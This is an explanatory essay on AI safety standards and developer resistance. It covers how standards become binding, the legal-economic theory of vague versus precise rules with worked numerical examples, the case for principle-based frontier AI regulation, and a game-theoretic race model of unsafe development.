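# Why AI developers resist safety standards they find too vague or too restrictive, and how this shapes the standards

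## What safety standards are and how they come to bind AI developers

A safety standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a stated requirement or recommended practice for making AI systems safe. Some are laws backed by fines, some are technical documents that companies may follow or ignore, and some are promises that companies make about their own conduct. They cover, for example, testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, protecting it from theft and reporting accidents. The most contested standards concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

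These companies often endorse safety standards in general while objecting to particular ones. They commonly complain that a standard is too vague for a developer to tell in advance what would satisfy it, or that it is too restrictive because it costs or forbids too much. A company can make both complaints about the same text, but they call for different remedies.

Legal scholars often use "standard" differently, to mean a general requirement that needs judgment to apply, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. "Principle" is the clearer word for that, and "rule" is clearer for a specific requirement that needs little judgment, such as a speed limit.

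### From company practice to law

Companies write their own safety standards, mostly as safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers founded, try to agree on shared testing methods. Formal standards bodies draft technical documents by committee consensus. The best known are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and Europe has its own in CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Some government agencies publish voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), while others issue binding regulations. Legislatures pass statutes, which take precedence over all of these.

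*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) sorts safety requirements into three levels: legislation, regulation and voluntary standards. Each level adds detail to the one above it, so highly specific statutes and highly abstract technical standards are both rare. A statute might require models to be safe and leave a committee of engineers to decide how to test for safety. Much of what developers care about is therefore decided in regulations and standards rather than in legislation.

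The usual route to a binding safety standard starts with company practice. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey of experts on what leading AI companies should do, describes four steps: companies experiment with different practices, some of these emerge as best practices, the best practices inform formal standards, and legislators write the standards into law. The safety framework has followed much of this route. According to Schuett and colleagues, the research organisation METR developed the idea, Anthropic and OpenAI adopted versions in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies committed to do something similar. California has since made publishing such a framework a legal duty. Government standards also influenced the first step, as Anthropic modelled its "AI Safety Levels" on the Biosafety Levels that US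 health agencies set for laboratories handling dangerous organisms.

O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, in an essay written before NIST had finished its framework, describe how the last step works in the United States. The government "incorporates by reference", which means that the law points to a standard a private body has already written instead of setting out technical requirements itself. The European Union (EU) commonly works in the opposite order, passing a law in general terms first and then asking the standards bodies to fill in the detail.

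In practice the steps overlap, as the 2023 survey notes. The EU passed its AI Act in May 2024, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. In the same year, Schuett and colleagues judged that best practices for dangerous-capability evaluations did not yet exist. The EU had therefore reached the fourth step before the industry had finished the second. Some proposals would put the steps in order. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) suggests that companies first agree in the Frontier Model Forum on which early abilities signal a dangerous one. ISO and IEC would then turn that agreement into an international standard, which company frameworks and future laws could incorporate by reference.

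Developers have a lot of influence at every stage because they employ most of the relevant experts and hold private information about what their models can do and which safeguards work. O'Keefe and colleagues see advantages in letting practitioners draft standards. Standards bodies can update a document faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and US antitrust law gives genuine standard-setting special protection, which makes it less risky for rival companies to work together on safety. They also list drawbacks, beginning with regulatory capture, in which rules come to favor the regulated companies at the public's expense. Industry employees fill many of the seats on standards bodies. A commenter on the essay, who had written an earlier report on the subject, doubted that standards do much to change what the leading companies do, though they work well for spreading those companies'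 practices to others.

### How a standard binds

Public promises bind developers the least. The Seoul commitments are voluntary, and a signatory's main reason to keep them is its reputation with customers, staff and governments. But a promise or a recommended practice can gain legal weight. O'Keefe and colleagues note that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had repeatedly implied that its laws may require companies to follow best practices and independent standards, or that following them at least helps to show compliance.

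A contract can make a safety standard enforceable. A bank or government department that buys access to a model can write the standard into the terms of purchase, and a supplier that falls short then risks paying damages or losing the customer. A buyer who cannot inspect the model can ask for a certificate instead, and private certification and auditing schemes can use standards as their criteria.

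A standard can also gain legal force through the courts, even if a developer never promised or contracted to follow it. When an injured person sues for negligence, the court asks whether the defendant took the precautions that a reasonable actor would have taken in the circumstances, and it may look to a published standard for the answer. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards, including NIST's framework, already carry legal force in this way. Reasonable care may require more than common practice. It is uncertain how much weight a court would give a voluntary standard in a case about a frontier model, but the standard could be used as evidence against a developer that never agreed to it, and following it would not guarantee that the developer won. Developers may therefore have good reason to fight over the wording of voluntary standards.

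Under a safe harbour, the legislature names a practice and protects whoever follows it from liability or penalties. This gives developers much more predictability, but injured people may lose a claim if the practice turns out to be inadequate. The argument therefore shifts to how demanding the named practice should be.

The EU has a related device called the presumption of conformity. The European Commission asks one or more of the three European standards bodies to draft a technical document, known as a harmonised standard, and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if satisfied with the result. Only after that citation are manufacturers who rely on the standard "automatically deemed compliant" with the corresponding law, as the Commission put it in a reply to the European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions. The standard stays voluntary, but a company that uses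 its own method has to show that the method meets the law. The first such standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, covers quality management, the internal procedures an organisation uses to keep its AI systems in line with the Act. According to the regulatory tracker Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission had cited it.

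A safety standard binds developers most tightly when they must comply with it before they can release a product. Operators of US nuclear power plants must follow the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations and detailed guidelines to obtain a licence, and a legislature could set a similar condition for frontier models. AI companies already set one for themselves in their safety frameworks, which typically include a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company cannot put its own specified safeguards in place. In that case, the company itself judges whether it has met the condition.

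The same document can serve in more than one of these roles without a change of wording. A framework that a company publishes as a promise may later appear in a customer's contract, a lawsuit or a statute. A developer that objects to a recommendation that seems harmless may be thinking of those later uses.

### Three scales

Public debate tends to sort safety standards along a single line, with loose, flexible ones at one end and tight, burdensome ones at the other. There are really three scales:

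- A standard is vague or precise according to how hard or easy it is to tell in advance whether given conduct meets it.
- It is prescriptive if it dictates the steps to take, and outcome-based if it fixes only the result to reach.
- It is restrictive or lenient according to how much it costs a developer or forbids it to do.

Schuett and colleagues note that "outcome-based", "performance-based" and "principle-based" regulation have all been used to mean much the same approach, because each is less specific than a rule, though some writers insist on the differences. The differences matter here because a limit on a measured result is outcome-based but can be precise, while an instruction to test thoroughly is vague even though it dictates a step.

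The scales can vary independently, as the following versions of a duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release show. The first three adapt wordings that Schuett and colleagues discuss. The test in the fourth is invented.

| Version of the requirement | Vague or precise | Prescriptive or outcome-based | Restrictive or lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models should be safe. | Very vague | Outcome-based | Anything from no burden to a ban, depending on who interprets it |
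| 2. Before release, the developer must use adequate methods to test the model for dangerous capabilities. | Vague, because of "adequate" | Prescribes a step but leaves the method open | Fairly lenient: some testing costs, and no result blocks release |
| 3. Before release, the developer must test whether the model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, involve an independent evaluator and take the results into account. | Fairly precise about the steps, vague about how results should count | Mostly prescriptive | Moderate: more money and time, and outside access, but no result automatically blocks release |
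| 4. Before release, the developer must run a named 200-question test under a fixed protocol, and may not release a model that answers more than 60 questions correctly. | Precise | Both: it dictates the test and sets the result | Depends on the pass mark |

The requirement becomes more precise with each version in the table, but not steadily more restrictive. Version 1 is the vaguest, yet it could be the most severe if a court applied it after an accident and awarded unlimited damages, or if a regulator took "safe" to mean free of any serious risk. Version 4 is the most precise, and its severity depends on one number, which could change without making the wording less clear. If the limit were 200 correct answers instead of 60, every model would pass and the developer would bear only the small cost of running the test. If it were zero, hardly any capable model could be sold.

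Real requirements vary in the same way. A duty to publish a model card, a short public description of a model, can be specific yet require little extra work from the leading developers, because the practice is already widespread. Schuett and colleagues note that a company may spend heavily to check its compliance with a long list of technical rules, but may find some principles easy to meet.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models asks providers to promote "a healthy risk culture", which is a vague requirement about process. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report issued by DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, interprets this and two neighbouring measures using best practices from other safety-critical industries. It focuses mostly on a measure that looks more concrete, which tells providers to allocate four kinds of responsibility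 for risk. The report finds that this measure most needs clarification, so even a list of named duties can apparently leave a company unsure what to do. It adds a detailed checklist for the measure.

Precision also has a limit specific to AI, because a model's score depends on elicitation, the work of drawing out what it can do through better prompts, extra tools or further training. Two testers can give the same model the same questions and get very different results. Version 4 is only as precise as its protocol, and if the protocol doesn't specify how hard the tester must try, a developer can pass by putting less effort into elicitation. This is one reason Schuett and colleagues would keep evaluation requirements abstract for now.

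Agreement on one version is weak evidence of agreement on the next. In the 2023 survey, 51 of the 92 experts approached responded, and 98% of respondents agreed that leading AI companies should evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* suggests that the abstract wording of its statements contributed to such high figures. The respondents endorsed something like version 2, and the survey did not ask them about a pass mark.

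### Forms of resistance

A company can oppose a safety standard openly by testifying against a bill, funding a campaign or asking a governor for a veto. Quieter opposition is harder to trace. A company can welcome a proposal and then try to weaken it, for example by replacing "must" with "should", or an outside audit with an internal review. It can ask for a later starting date, or try to move the decision to a friendlier forum, from a state to the federal government or from a legislature to a technical committee. If the standard is voluntary, it can decline to sign.

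A developer that calls a required test unworkable may be trying to weaken the requirement, or may be right about the test. A delay in the rules can also have more than one cause. In July 2026 an amendment to the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Companies gained time, but the postponement does not by itself show that their lobbying produced it. The legislators wrote in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) that "the delayed preparation of standards" had helped to make compliance more burdensome than expected.

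Technical committees deserve similar caution. Schuett and colleagues warn that a regulator may hesitate to delegate to a body that industry dominates, especially if its process is opaque and the regulator cannot take the task back. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman pressed the Commission to make the development of EU AI standards more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Consumers are also represented in the European process, though. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to that standard from the beginning and argued for clear requirements.

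The three scales suggest a way to tell the two complaints apart. If a developer's real objection is vagueness, it should accept a more precise text that is just as demanding. If it still objects, or accepts only a precise text that is less demanding, its objection is more likely to be about cost or lost freedom. Legislators rarely make this comparison possible, because they usually change the wording and the burden together, so researchers have to infer motives from theory, experiments, statements and conduct. A second question for that evidence is whether developers' resistance changes the result, or whether legislators and standards bodies would have adopted much the same text without it.

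## The theory of vague and precise rules

Lawyers and economists worked out most of the theory of vague and precise requirements before frontier AI existed, using pilots, railways and farms as examples. Part of it is about how lawmakers decide how much detail to write into the law, and the rest is about how companies decide how much to spend on safety when they are unsure what the law requires. A company can have good reasons to dislike a vague duty even when the legislature had good reasons to write it.

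### Three tests of a well-drafted rule

The legal scholar Colin Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), split precision into three qualities. Diver uses "rule" for any wording in which an agency states its policy. A rule is transparent if its words have well-defined meanings that the people concerned all accept. It is accessible if they can apply it to a real situation without too much effort, and congruent if following it produces the behaviour the lawmaker wanted. (In AI policy, "transparency" usually means disclosing information about a model, which is something else.)

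Diver's example is the retirement of airline pilots. Suppose a lawmaker wants pilots to stop flying once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements. Diver compares three ways to write this down:

- An age limit: nobody may fly a commercial airliner after their sixtieth birthday. This was the US rule at the time.
- A general duty: nobody may do so if they pose an unreasonable risk of an accident.
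- Medical tables: nobody may do so if their age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements match a disqualifying combination in the tables.

The age limit is the most transparent, and anyone can apply it in seconds, but it grounds many safe pilots and may keep some dangerous ones in the air. The general duty looks close to the lawmaker's aim, but people will interpret "unreasonable" very differently. The tables are objective and may accurately separate safe pilots from dangerous ones, but they are hard to use.

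Diver doubts that any fourth version avoids these trade-offs. An exception to the age limit for "reasonably healthy" pilots makes the rule vague again. An exception for anyone "able to press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes" is clear but has little to do with flying. Adding factors such as age, alertness and skill to the general duty helps little unless the lawmaker also explains how much each one counts.

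Requirements for AI models involve the same trade-offs. A fixed pass mark on a named test is transparent and fairly easy to apply, but it could block a harmless model or pass a dangerous one. A duty to test by "adequate" methods can avoid these errors, but two developers could read it in good faith and do very different amounts of testing.

A rule's transparency depends on how its audience understands it as well as on its wording. If every pilot and official understood "unreasonable risk" to mean "older than 60", the general duty would be as transparent as the age limit. Diver suggests that researchers could measure the three qualities by asking a sample of the rule's audience to apply it to hypothetical cases. Agreement among the respondents would indicate transparency, agreement with the lawmaker's preferred answers would indicate congruence, and the time or money they spent would indicate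 accessibility. By this measure, "adequate testing" could become more transparent as developers settle on common methods, even if nobody changes the text.

Diver argues that lawmakers should choose between wordings by weighing the costs and benefits of each: how many people comply, how often the rule catches the wrong cases or misses the right ones, and how much it costs to write and apply. The balance varies by subject. Clear wording matters most where people can easily hide harmful conduct, such as the unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals. More flexible or intricate wording makes sense where misclassifying a case has serious consequences. Agencies with many cases to decide tend to prefer clear-cut rules. Of four US agencies Diver studied, the one responsible for mine safety had the most cases and the clearest standard for setting penalties.

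Diver predicts that legislatures will tend to write vague texts, because agreeing on detail gets harder as they have more members and those members' values differ more. A vague duty in an AI statute may therefore reflect the difficulty of assembling a majority rather than any view about how to regulate AI. Diver also predicts that criteria for granting licences will tend to be vaguer than prohibitions, because the official has to predict future conduct and judge a large, complicated activity instead of a single act. If this holds for frontier models, a law requiring permission before release would restrict developers severely and give them little guidance on how to obtain that permission.

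### Deciding before or after people act

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow, a Harvard legal scholar and economist, distinguished rules from principles by when their content is decided. Under a rule, in the narrower sense of a specific requirement, the lawmaker decides the content before people act. Under a principle, which Kaplow calls a "standard", a court or regulator decides it afterwards. Drivers know in advance how fast is too fast under a speed limit, but under a ban on excessive speed they may find out in court.

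Whether the law sets a precise rule or a vague principle, someone has to find out how dangerous the activity is and which precautions are worth their cost. A lawmaker who writes a rule pays for this work once, including for situations that never arise. A principle saves the lawmaker that money, but each company then has to predict what a court would decide, often with the help of lawyers and experts, and the court has to settle the question in each dispute.

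This is why precise rules suit conduct that happens often. Suppose working out a detailed testing protocol costs $10 million, and each model release under a vague duty costs the developer and the authorities an extra $1 million in advice and argument. If there are only five releases before the protocol goes out of date, the vague duty is $5 million cheaper, but if there are fifty, the protocol is $40 million cheaper. The protocol saves this money only if the releases are similar, because if every model needed its own protocol, the lawmaker would have to spend the $10 million each time.

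Rules have another advantage when people would otherwise not bother to find out what the law requires. A large developer can pay for a legal opinion on what "adequate" means, but a small one may guess. If a rule makes the answer easy to learn, more people will learn it and act on it.

Kaplow also separates timing from complexity. Diver's age limit is a simple rule, and his medical tables are a complex one. People who call rules crude are often comparing a simple rule with a principle that they imagine a court applying carefully to every detail of the case. But a court could also apply a principle crudely, for example by treating every developer that skipped an outside evaluation as careless.

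According to this theory, detailed rules suit frontier models poorly because only a few companies release such models, the models differ from one another, and the best ways to test them change quickly. Detailed rules suit incident reports and model cards better, because developers produce these documents repeatedly and their useful contents vary less.

The meaning of a rule can also be settled partly before and partly after companies act. A court that decides the first case under a principle settles part of its meaning for later cases, so the first developer to be sued may pay for clarity that also benefits its rivals. A regulator can publish guidance after the law passes but before most companies have to act, as the European Commission's digital department did with its checklist on responsibility for risk. Such guidance could address a complaint about vagueness without a new statute.

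### Why uncertainty can cause too much caution or too little

A vague law can weaken the incentive to be careful, as people often assume, but it can also strengthen it. Calfee and Craswell showed this in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. They had already discussed the legal applications in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984).

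One of their examples is a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. The company gains from taking more risk, because it can run more trains or spend less on spark-catching equipment, while the neighbours bear the expected damage. A court will decide how much risk was acceptable, and a company that exceeded that level must pay for the damage. If the company knows what level the court will choose, and that level is correct, it takes exactly the permitted amount of risk, because taking less would give up profit for no legal benefit and taking more would cost it more in damages than it gained.

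The trouble starts when the company has to act before it knows where the line is. Call its level of risk *x*, the expected damage at that level *L(x)*, and the chance that a court will find the level excessive *F(x)*. The company then expects to pay *F(x)* times *L(x)*. At the level that is best for society as a whole, *x\**, the effect on its expected profit of taking slightly more risk is

[1 − *F(x\*)*] *L′(x\*)* − *F′(x\*)* *L(x\*)*,

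where the prime marks how fast a quantity rises as risk increases. The first term is the share of the additional damage that the company expects to escape, because the court may find that it did nothing wrong. This pushes it towards too little care. The second term is the extra chance of having to pay for all of the damage, and it pushes the company towards too much care. If the total is positive the company under-complies, and if it is negative the company over-complies. Theory alone does not reveal which will happen.

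The second term arises because the penalty jumps at the legal standard. A company that just meets the standard pays nothing, while one that just misses it pays for the whole loss, so companies have a reason to take more care than the standard requires. Courts sometimes order a careless company to pay only for the damage it would have avoided by complying. The penalty for a slight violation is then almost nothing, the second term disappears, and uncertainty can only lead to too little care. Developers facing equally vague duties could therefore behave quite differently, depending on how a court would calculate damages.

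Calfee and Craswell draw several conclusions that go against common assumptions:

- Errors do not cancel out. Even if the court is equally likely to be too strict or too lenient, companies may take systematically too much care or too little.
- Higher penalties are not always the remedy. Economists often recommend multiplying a penalty to make up for the chance that an offender escapes it, for example by ten if only one offender in ten pays. When companies are already over-complying, the right multiplier may be less than one.
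- Tightening the requirement usually increases care, but it can backfire. It may leave a careless company so far beyond the probable line that a modest improvement would hardly change its chances in court.

The results depend on a simple model in which all companies have the same costs and benefits, maximise expected profit and are neutral towards risk. A risk-neutral company treats a 50% chance of losing $20 million as equal to a sure loss of $10 million. An appendix shows that companies that dislike risk have a stronger tendency to over-comply.

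### A worked example

A simplified example shows both effects. Suppose a developer is deciding how much to spend on testing and safeguarding a model. If it spends less than the required amount, it is at fault and faces an expected liability of $30 million, no matter how far short it falls. If it spends the required amount or more, it owes nothing.

| What the developer knows about the requirement | What it spends | Its expected total cost |
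|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 20 | 20 | 20 |
| It is equally likely to lie anywhere from 15 to 25 | 25 | 25 |
| It is exactly 29 | 29 | 29 |
| It is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 40 | 0 | 30 |

When the requirement is exactly 20, the choice is between spending 20 and being liable for 30, so the developer complies.

When the requirement lies somewhere from 15 to 25 million, each additional million spent within that range reduces the developer's chance of being at fault by 10 percentage points, which saves 3 million in expected liability. The developer therefore keeps spending until it reaches 25 million, where it is certain not to be at fault. It spends 5 million more than the average requirement only because it doesn't know the exact requirement.

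When the requirement could be anywhere from 0 to 40 million, each additional million spent reduces the chance of being at fault by only 2.5 percentage points. That saves 0.75 million in expected liability, which is less than the million spent. The developer's best choice is to spend nothing and accept the liability of 30 million.

Both vague cases have an average requirement of 20 and differ only in the width of the range. In this example, the developer at first spends more on precaution as the range widens. With a range from 12 to 28, it spends 28. Once the range extends beyond 10 to 30, however, making certain to avoid liability costs more than the liability itself, so the developer spends nothing.

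The example also shows how a company can sincerely want both certainty and latitude. The mildly vague requirement costs the developer 25, so it would prefer a known requirement of 20, which saves it 5. It would even accept a known requirement of 24, although that is stricter than the average of the vague range, but it would refuse one of 29. The same calculation can lead a company to ask for clarity and then reject a precise bill, which a legislator might mistake for a sign that the request was insincere.

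This complicates the suggestion that a developer whose real objection is vagueness should accept an equally demanding precise text. In the example, "equally demanding" could mean the average requirement of 20 or the 25 the developer actually spends. Refusing a precise requirement of 20 would be strong evidence that the developer's real objection was not vagueness, but refusing one of 29 would be only weak evidence of that.

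Most importantly, the example ignores the fact that spending on safety reduces accidents. The developer that spends nothing does so partly because its liability stays at 30 however careful it is. Suppose instead that each million it spends also lowers its expected liability by half a million. Under the very vague requirement, its best choice is now to spend 10, for an expected total cost of 28.75. Under the mildly vague one, it still spends 25. The drop to zero is therefore an extreme result, but very vague requirements can still leave spending well below the average requirement.

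The example also assumes that every developer at fault pays. But an injured person may not sue or may fail to prove what caused the harm, and a catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth. If bankruptcy limited a developer's expected liability to 18, the developer would ignore even a known requirement of 20. A developer may also spend more than the example predicts, either to protect its reputation or because its managers want to prevent harm. A rival's spending can also change what a developer can afford.

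A developer may not know which tests a court will expect, or how many. Spending more on the wrong tests would not protect it, because courts do not judge safety by the amount a company spends. The developer can reduce its uncertainty by paying for legal advice, asking the regulator, or helping to write a technical standard that narrows the range of tests a court might expect.

### Which kinds of uncertainty a company dislikes

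Vagueness does not always raise a company's costs. In the example above, a known requirement of 29 costs the developer 29. If the requirement were equally likely to be 5 or 53, the average would still be 29, but the developer could spend 5 and accept an even chance of a penalty of 30, for an expected total cost of 20. When the penalty does not depend on how far a company falls short, theory therefore does not show in general whether companies should prefer clear law.

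In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), Baker and Raskolnikov get clearer answers by looking at how regulators enforce the law. They argue that enforcers tend to pursue the worst violations, which are easier to prove and may bring larger penalties. Their main example is a livestock farm that faces closer regulation if an official decides it is a "significant contributor" of water pollution. The farm must choose how much waste to capture without knowing how the official will interpret "significant".

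In their model, a farm is more likely to be punished the larger its shortfall. Suppose the farm does 20 units of pollution control. If the law is certain to require 20, the farm has no shortfall. If the law is equally likely to require 10 or 30, the farm falls 10 short half the time, so its average shortfall is 5, and it gets no reward for exceeding the requirement by 10 the other half. Spreading out the possible requirements like this, without changing their average, always makes the farm worse off. The same is true if punishment is certain but the fine grows with the shortfall.

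The result holds even if the company is not risk-averse. Large corporations can usually absorb a loss, but frontier developers may still have a sound financial reason to dislike vague duties. Their complaints about vagueness would be easy to explain if a regulator could fine them more for worse violations, or had so few staff that it pursued only the worst ones.

The result reverses when a company needs approval before it acts. Baker and Raskolnikov assume a cautious regulator, which approves an application only if it clears the requirement comfortably. The regulator refuses an application whether it falls slightly or far short, so the applicant loses nothing more if the law turns out to be very strict. But the applicant gains permission if the law turns out to require very little, so greater vagueness helps it. A developer could therefore consistently object to a vague liability law and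 welcome vague criteria for a licence, although it might still prefer to need no licence at all.

Other kinds of uncertainty are harmless in their model, because a risk-neutral company does not care how much the inspection rate or fine varies if the average stays the same. A regulator that wants to keep companies guessing would do them less harm by inspecting unpredictably than by leaving the requirement unclear.

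Baker and Raskolnikov cite as evidence a survey of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions, conducted by the accounting firm Grant Thornton during an overhaul of international tax rules. Three quarters said they would accept higher taxes in exchange for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning. This fits the model and resembles the worked example, in which a developer accepts a stricter but known requirement. However, it is weak evidence about AI. The businesses did not have to pay higher taxes as a result of their answers, and the survey does not establish why they value clarity. Baker and Raskolnikov acknowledge that companies may also avoid risk because they have cautious managers, are short of cash or fear bankruptcy.

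A company may not know whether it complies with a rule even when the rule is precise. Baker and Raskolnikov find that companies also lose when the requirement is clear but the regulator measures their conduct with error. Calfee and Craswell note that random measurement errors by courts affect incentives in much the same way as an uncertain requirement. Measurement error is a particular problem for AI because a model's score depends so much on how testers elicit its capabilities. If a law forbids scores above 60 and an official retest might return anything from 50 to 70, a developer whose own test returned 58 does not know whether it may release the model.

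Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, argues more broadly against treating unclear law as the main problem. Muchmore considers legal uncertainty less serious than people usually suppose, given how common doubts about the facts, and about how the law applies to them, are in everyday life. Making the law certain also does not settle how strict it should be. In the worked example, known requirements of 20 and 29 are equally certain, but the difference of 9 reduces either the developer's profits or the public's protection, and a general call for clarity does not settle which of them should bear the loss.

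### The case for starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues apply this older literature to frontier AI. They recommend that policymakers begin with high-level principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, while regulators and independent third parties closely watch how developers comply. They also say governments should urgently build the expertise this requires, and that the requirements should gradually become more specific as best practices emerge and regulators become more capable.

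They recommend choosing the level of detail separately for each requirement. A requirement can be more specific if experts understand the risk, know which behaviour reduces it and place a high value on legal certainty. It can be less specific if companies' interests already match the public's. Who should add the detail depends on who has the knowledge, who can update the text quickly, whose interests are closest to the public's, and whether anyone can supervise them.

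The authors use these questions to assess nine safety practices from a list that the UK government published in 2023. Their answers differ considerably between practices:

- Safety frameworks should stay fairly abstract. Experts disagree about which safeguards would be adequate for which dangerous capabilities, and companies hold most of the relevant knowledge. A law could require a framework and describe its main parts, leaving the company to set the thresholds and regulators to supervise the result.
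- Reporting duties can be quite specific. Governments know fairly well which information they want, and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. Regulators can write these duties themselves, because they often collect information and industry is less likely to sway them than a standards body.
- Security requirements fall in between. Protecting a model from theft depends on many technical details, and defences specific to AI are still developing. But national security experts have long experience with sophisticated attackers and have already helped to produce fairly prescriptive guidance.

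The overall recommendation rests on seven assumptions, which the authors state openly:

- The risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still at an early stage.
- Developers are best placed to invent better practices.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
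- Frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

The first three support principles fairly directly. If nobody yet knows the best test, a law that prescribes one may entrench a poor method and discourage companies from finding a better one. The fourth could support either approach, because companies might exploit the freedom a principle leaves them or follow the wording of a detailed rule while ignoring its purpose. Schuett and colleagues see this conflict of interest as a reason for close oversight, whatever the level of detail.

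If any of the assumptions fails, they say, a more rule-based approach might be better. Policymakers could then specify permitted training methods, list prohibited capabilities or limit the computing power used in training. The authors think this approach would suit a world in which adequate safeguards already exist, universities and others can improve them as well as developers can, and legal certainty is a central aim. Writing in 2024, they did not believe this was generally the case.

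Developers' complaints most directly challenge the paper's assumption that developers can tolerate uncertainty. The paper supports this assumption by noting that only a handful of companies build frontier models, and that these companies have millions of customers and valuations in the billions. This shows that the companies can survive uncertainty, but not that they will respond to it with the right amount of care. The developer in the worked example can afford to pay 30, yet spends nothing on safety when the requirement is vague enough. A defender of principles must also argue that the uncertainty will stay moderate.

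Close oversight could keep the uncertainty moderate. Schuett and colleagues suggest that developers might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, before they deploy it, and that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. A developer in regular contact with its regulator can learn what is missing before release, which in the example could narrow the range from 0–40 to 15–25. A court that applies a duty of reasonable care after an accident gives no such help. Developers might therefore tolerate a vague duty under a competent supervisor but reject the same duty if only a court would interpret it.

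The argument therefore depends heavily on regulators' capacity. If regulators are more expert than the authors assume, they could write sound rules sooner. If they lack the capacity even to judge a safety case, principles may leave developers to assess their own compliance. Detailed rules would not obviously solve that problem, because the same regulators would have to write them, which the authors consider harder than judging a safety case. A government with weak regulators might do better with simple duties that an ordinary official can check, such as publishing a document or reporting an incident by a deadline.

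The paper compares this path with US nuclear regulation, which moved in the opposite direction. Regulators began with specific requirements for power plants, but these failed to prevent serious accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979, and many people considered them too burdensome. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore moved towards principles from the 1990s. Regulators could start with detailed rules partly because the US military had developed the technology, which initially gave the government more expertise than the industry. In frontier AI, the companies had the expertise before the government did.

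## Models of competition: when a developer gains from a standard

The railway in Calfee and Craswell's example decides how careful to be without considering other railways. AI developers compete for the same customers, so the value of a safety standard to one of them depends partly on what it does to the others. A standard that costs a company money can still leave it better off, in at least five ways:

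- It can stop rivals from undercutting the company on safety. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. If every developer has to run the tests, the delay costs each of them less.
- It can reassure customers. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives the example of airlines, which benefit commercially because governments watch safety closely and investigate every incident. An accident at one company can also damage trust in the rest. After Three Mile Island, the US nuclear industry created and paid for its own private regulator to evaluate plants.
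- It can replace many conflicting rules with one. Suppose five states each require a different safety report that costs $2 million to prepare. A single national report costing $6 million would be more demanding than any of them, yet it would save the developer $4 million. A weak national rule would save it even more, so support for a single rule does not reveal how strict a rule the company wants.
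- It can offer a defence in court, and a developer may accept a somewhat stricter requirement in return for that certainty. This is worth little to a company that does not expect anyone to sue it.
- It can burden competitors more than the company itself.

### A race between two companies

Most economic models of AI safety concern undercutting, and they usually describe it as a race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a simple version from Domingos and Han. In each round, two companies choose between safe development, which moves a company forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moves it 1.5. The race has a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onward, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The companies earn money along the way, and the winner takes a large prize, which the companies split if they tie. But a company that has chosen unsafe development may suffer a disaster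 that wipes out everything it earned, and each unsafe choice makes this more likely.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives the average payoffs when each company sticks to one course throughout. If a company that is always unsafe has a 40% chance of disaster, they are:

| | Company B is safe | Company B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A is safe** | A gets 59, B gets 59 | A gets 5.4, B gets 73 |
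| **Company A is unsafe** | A gets 73, B gets 5.4 | A gets 40.8, B gets 40.8 |

A does better by being unsafe whether B is safe (73 against 59) or unsafe (40.8 against 5.4). B faces the same choice, so both are unsafe and get 40.8, although each would have got 59 if both had been safe.

A promise to be safe changes none of these numbers. Both companies could sign it sincerely, and each would still gain 14 by breaking it. A penalty does change them, but only if it is large and likely enough. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught:

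| Expected penalty for unsafe development | Best choice if the rival is safe | Best choice if the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a promise only) | Unsafe (73 against 59) | Unsafe (40.8 against 5.4) |
| 10 | Unsafe (63 against 59) | Unsafe (30.8 against 5.4) |
| 20 | Safe (59 against 53) | Unsafe (20.8 against 5.4) |
| 40 | Safe (59 against 33) | Safe (5.4 against 0.8) |

An expected penalty of 20 deters violations only if each company trusts the other to comply, while an expected penalty of 40 deters them even without that trust. But if inspectors catch only a quarter of violations, a fine of 40 amounts to an expected penalty of 10, and both companies go back to violating the standard.

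Each company gains about 18 from a standard that binds them both, so each has a selfish reason to lobby for one and even help pay to enforce it. A company gets only 5.4 if it has to comply and its rival does not. A developer could therefore support a national law but oppose one with the same requirements that doesn't cover its main competitors.

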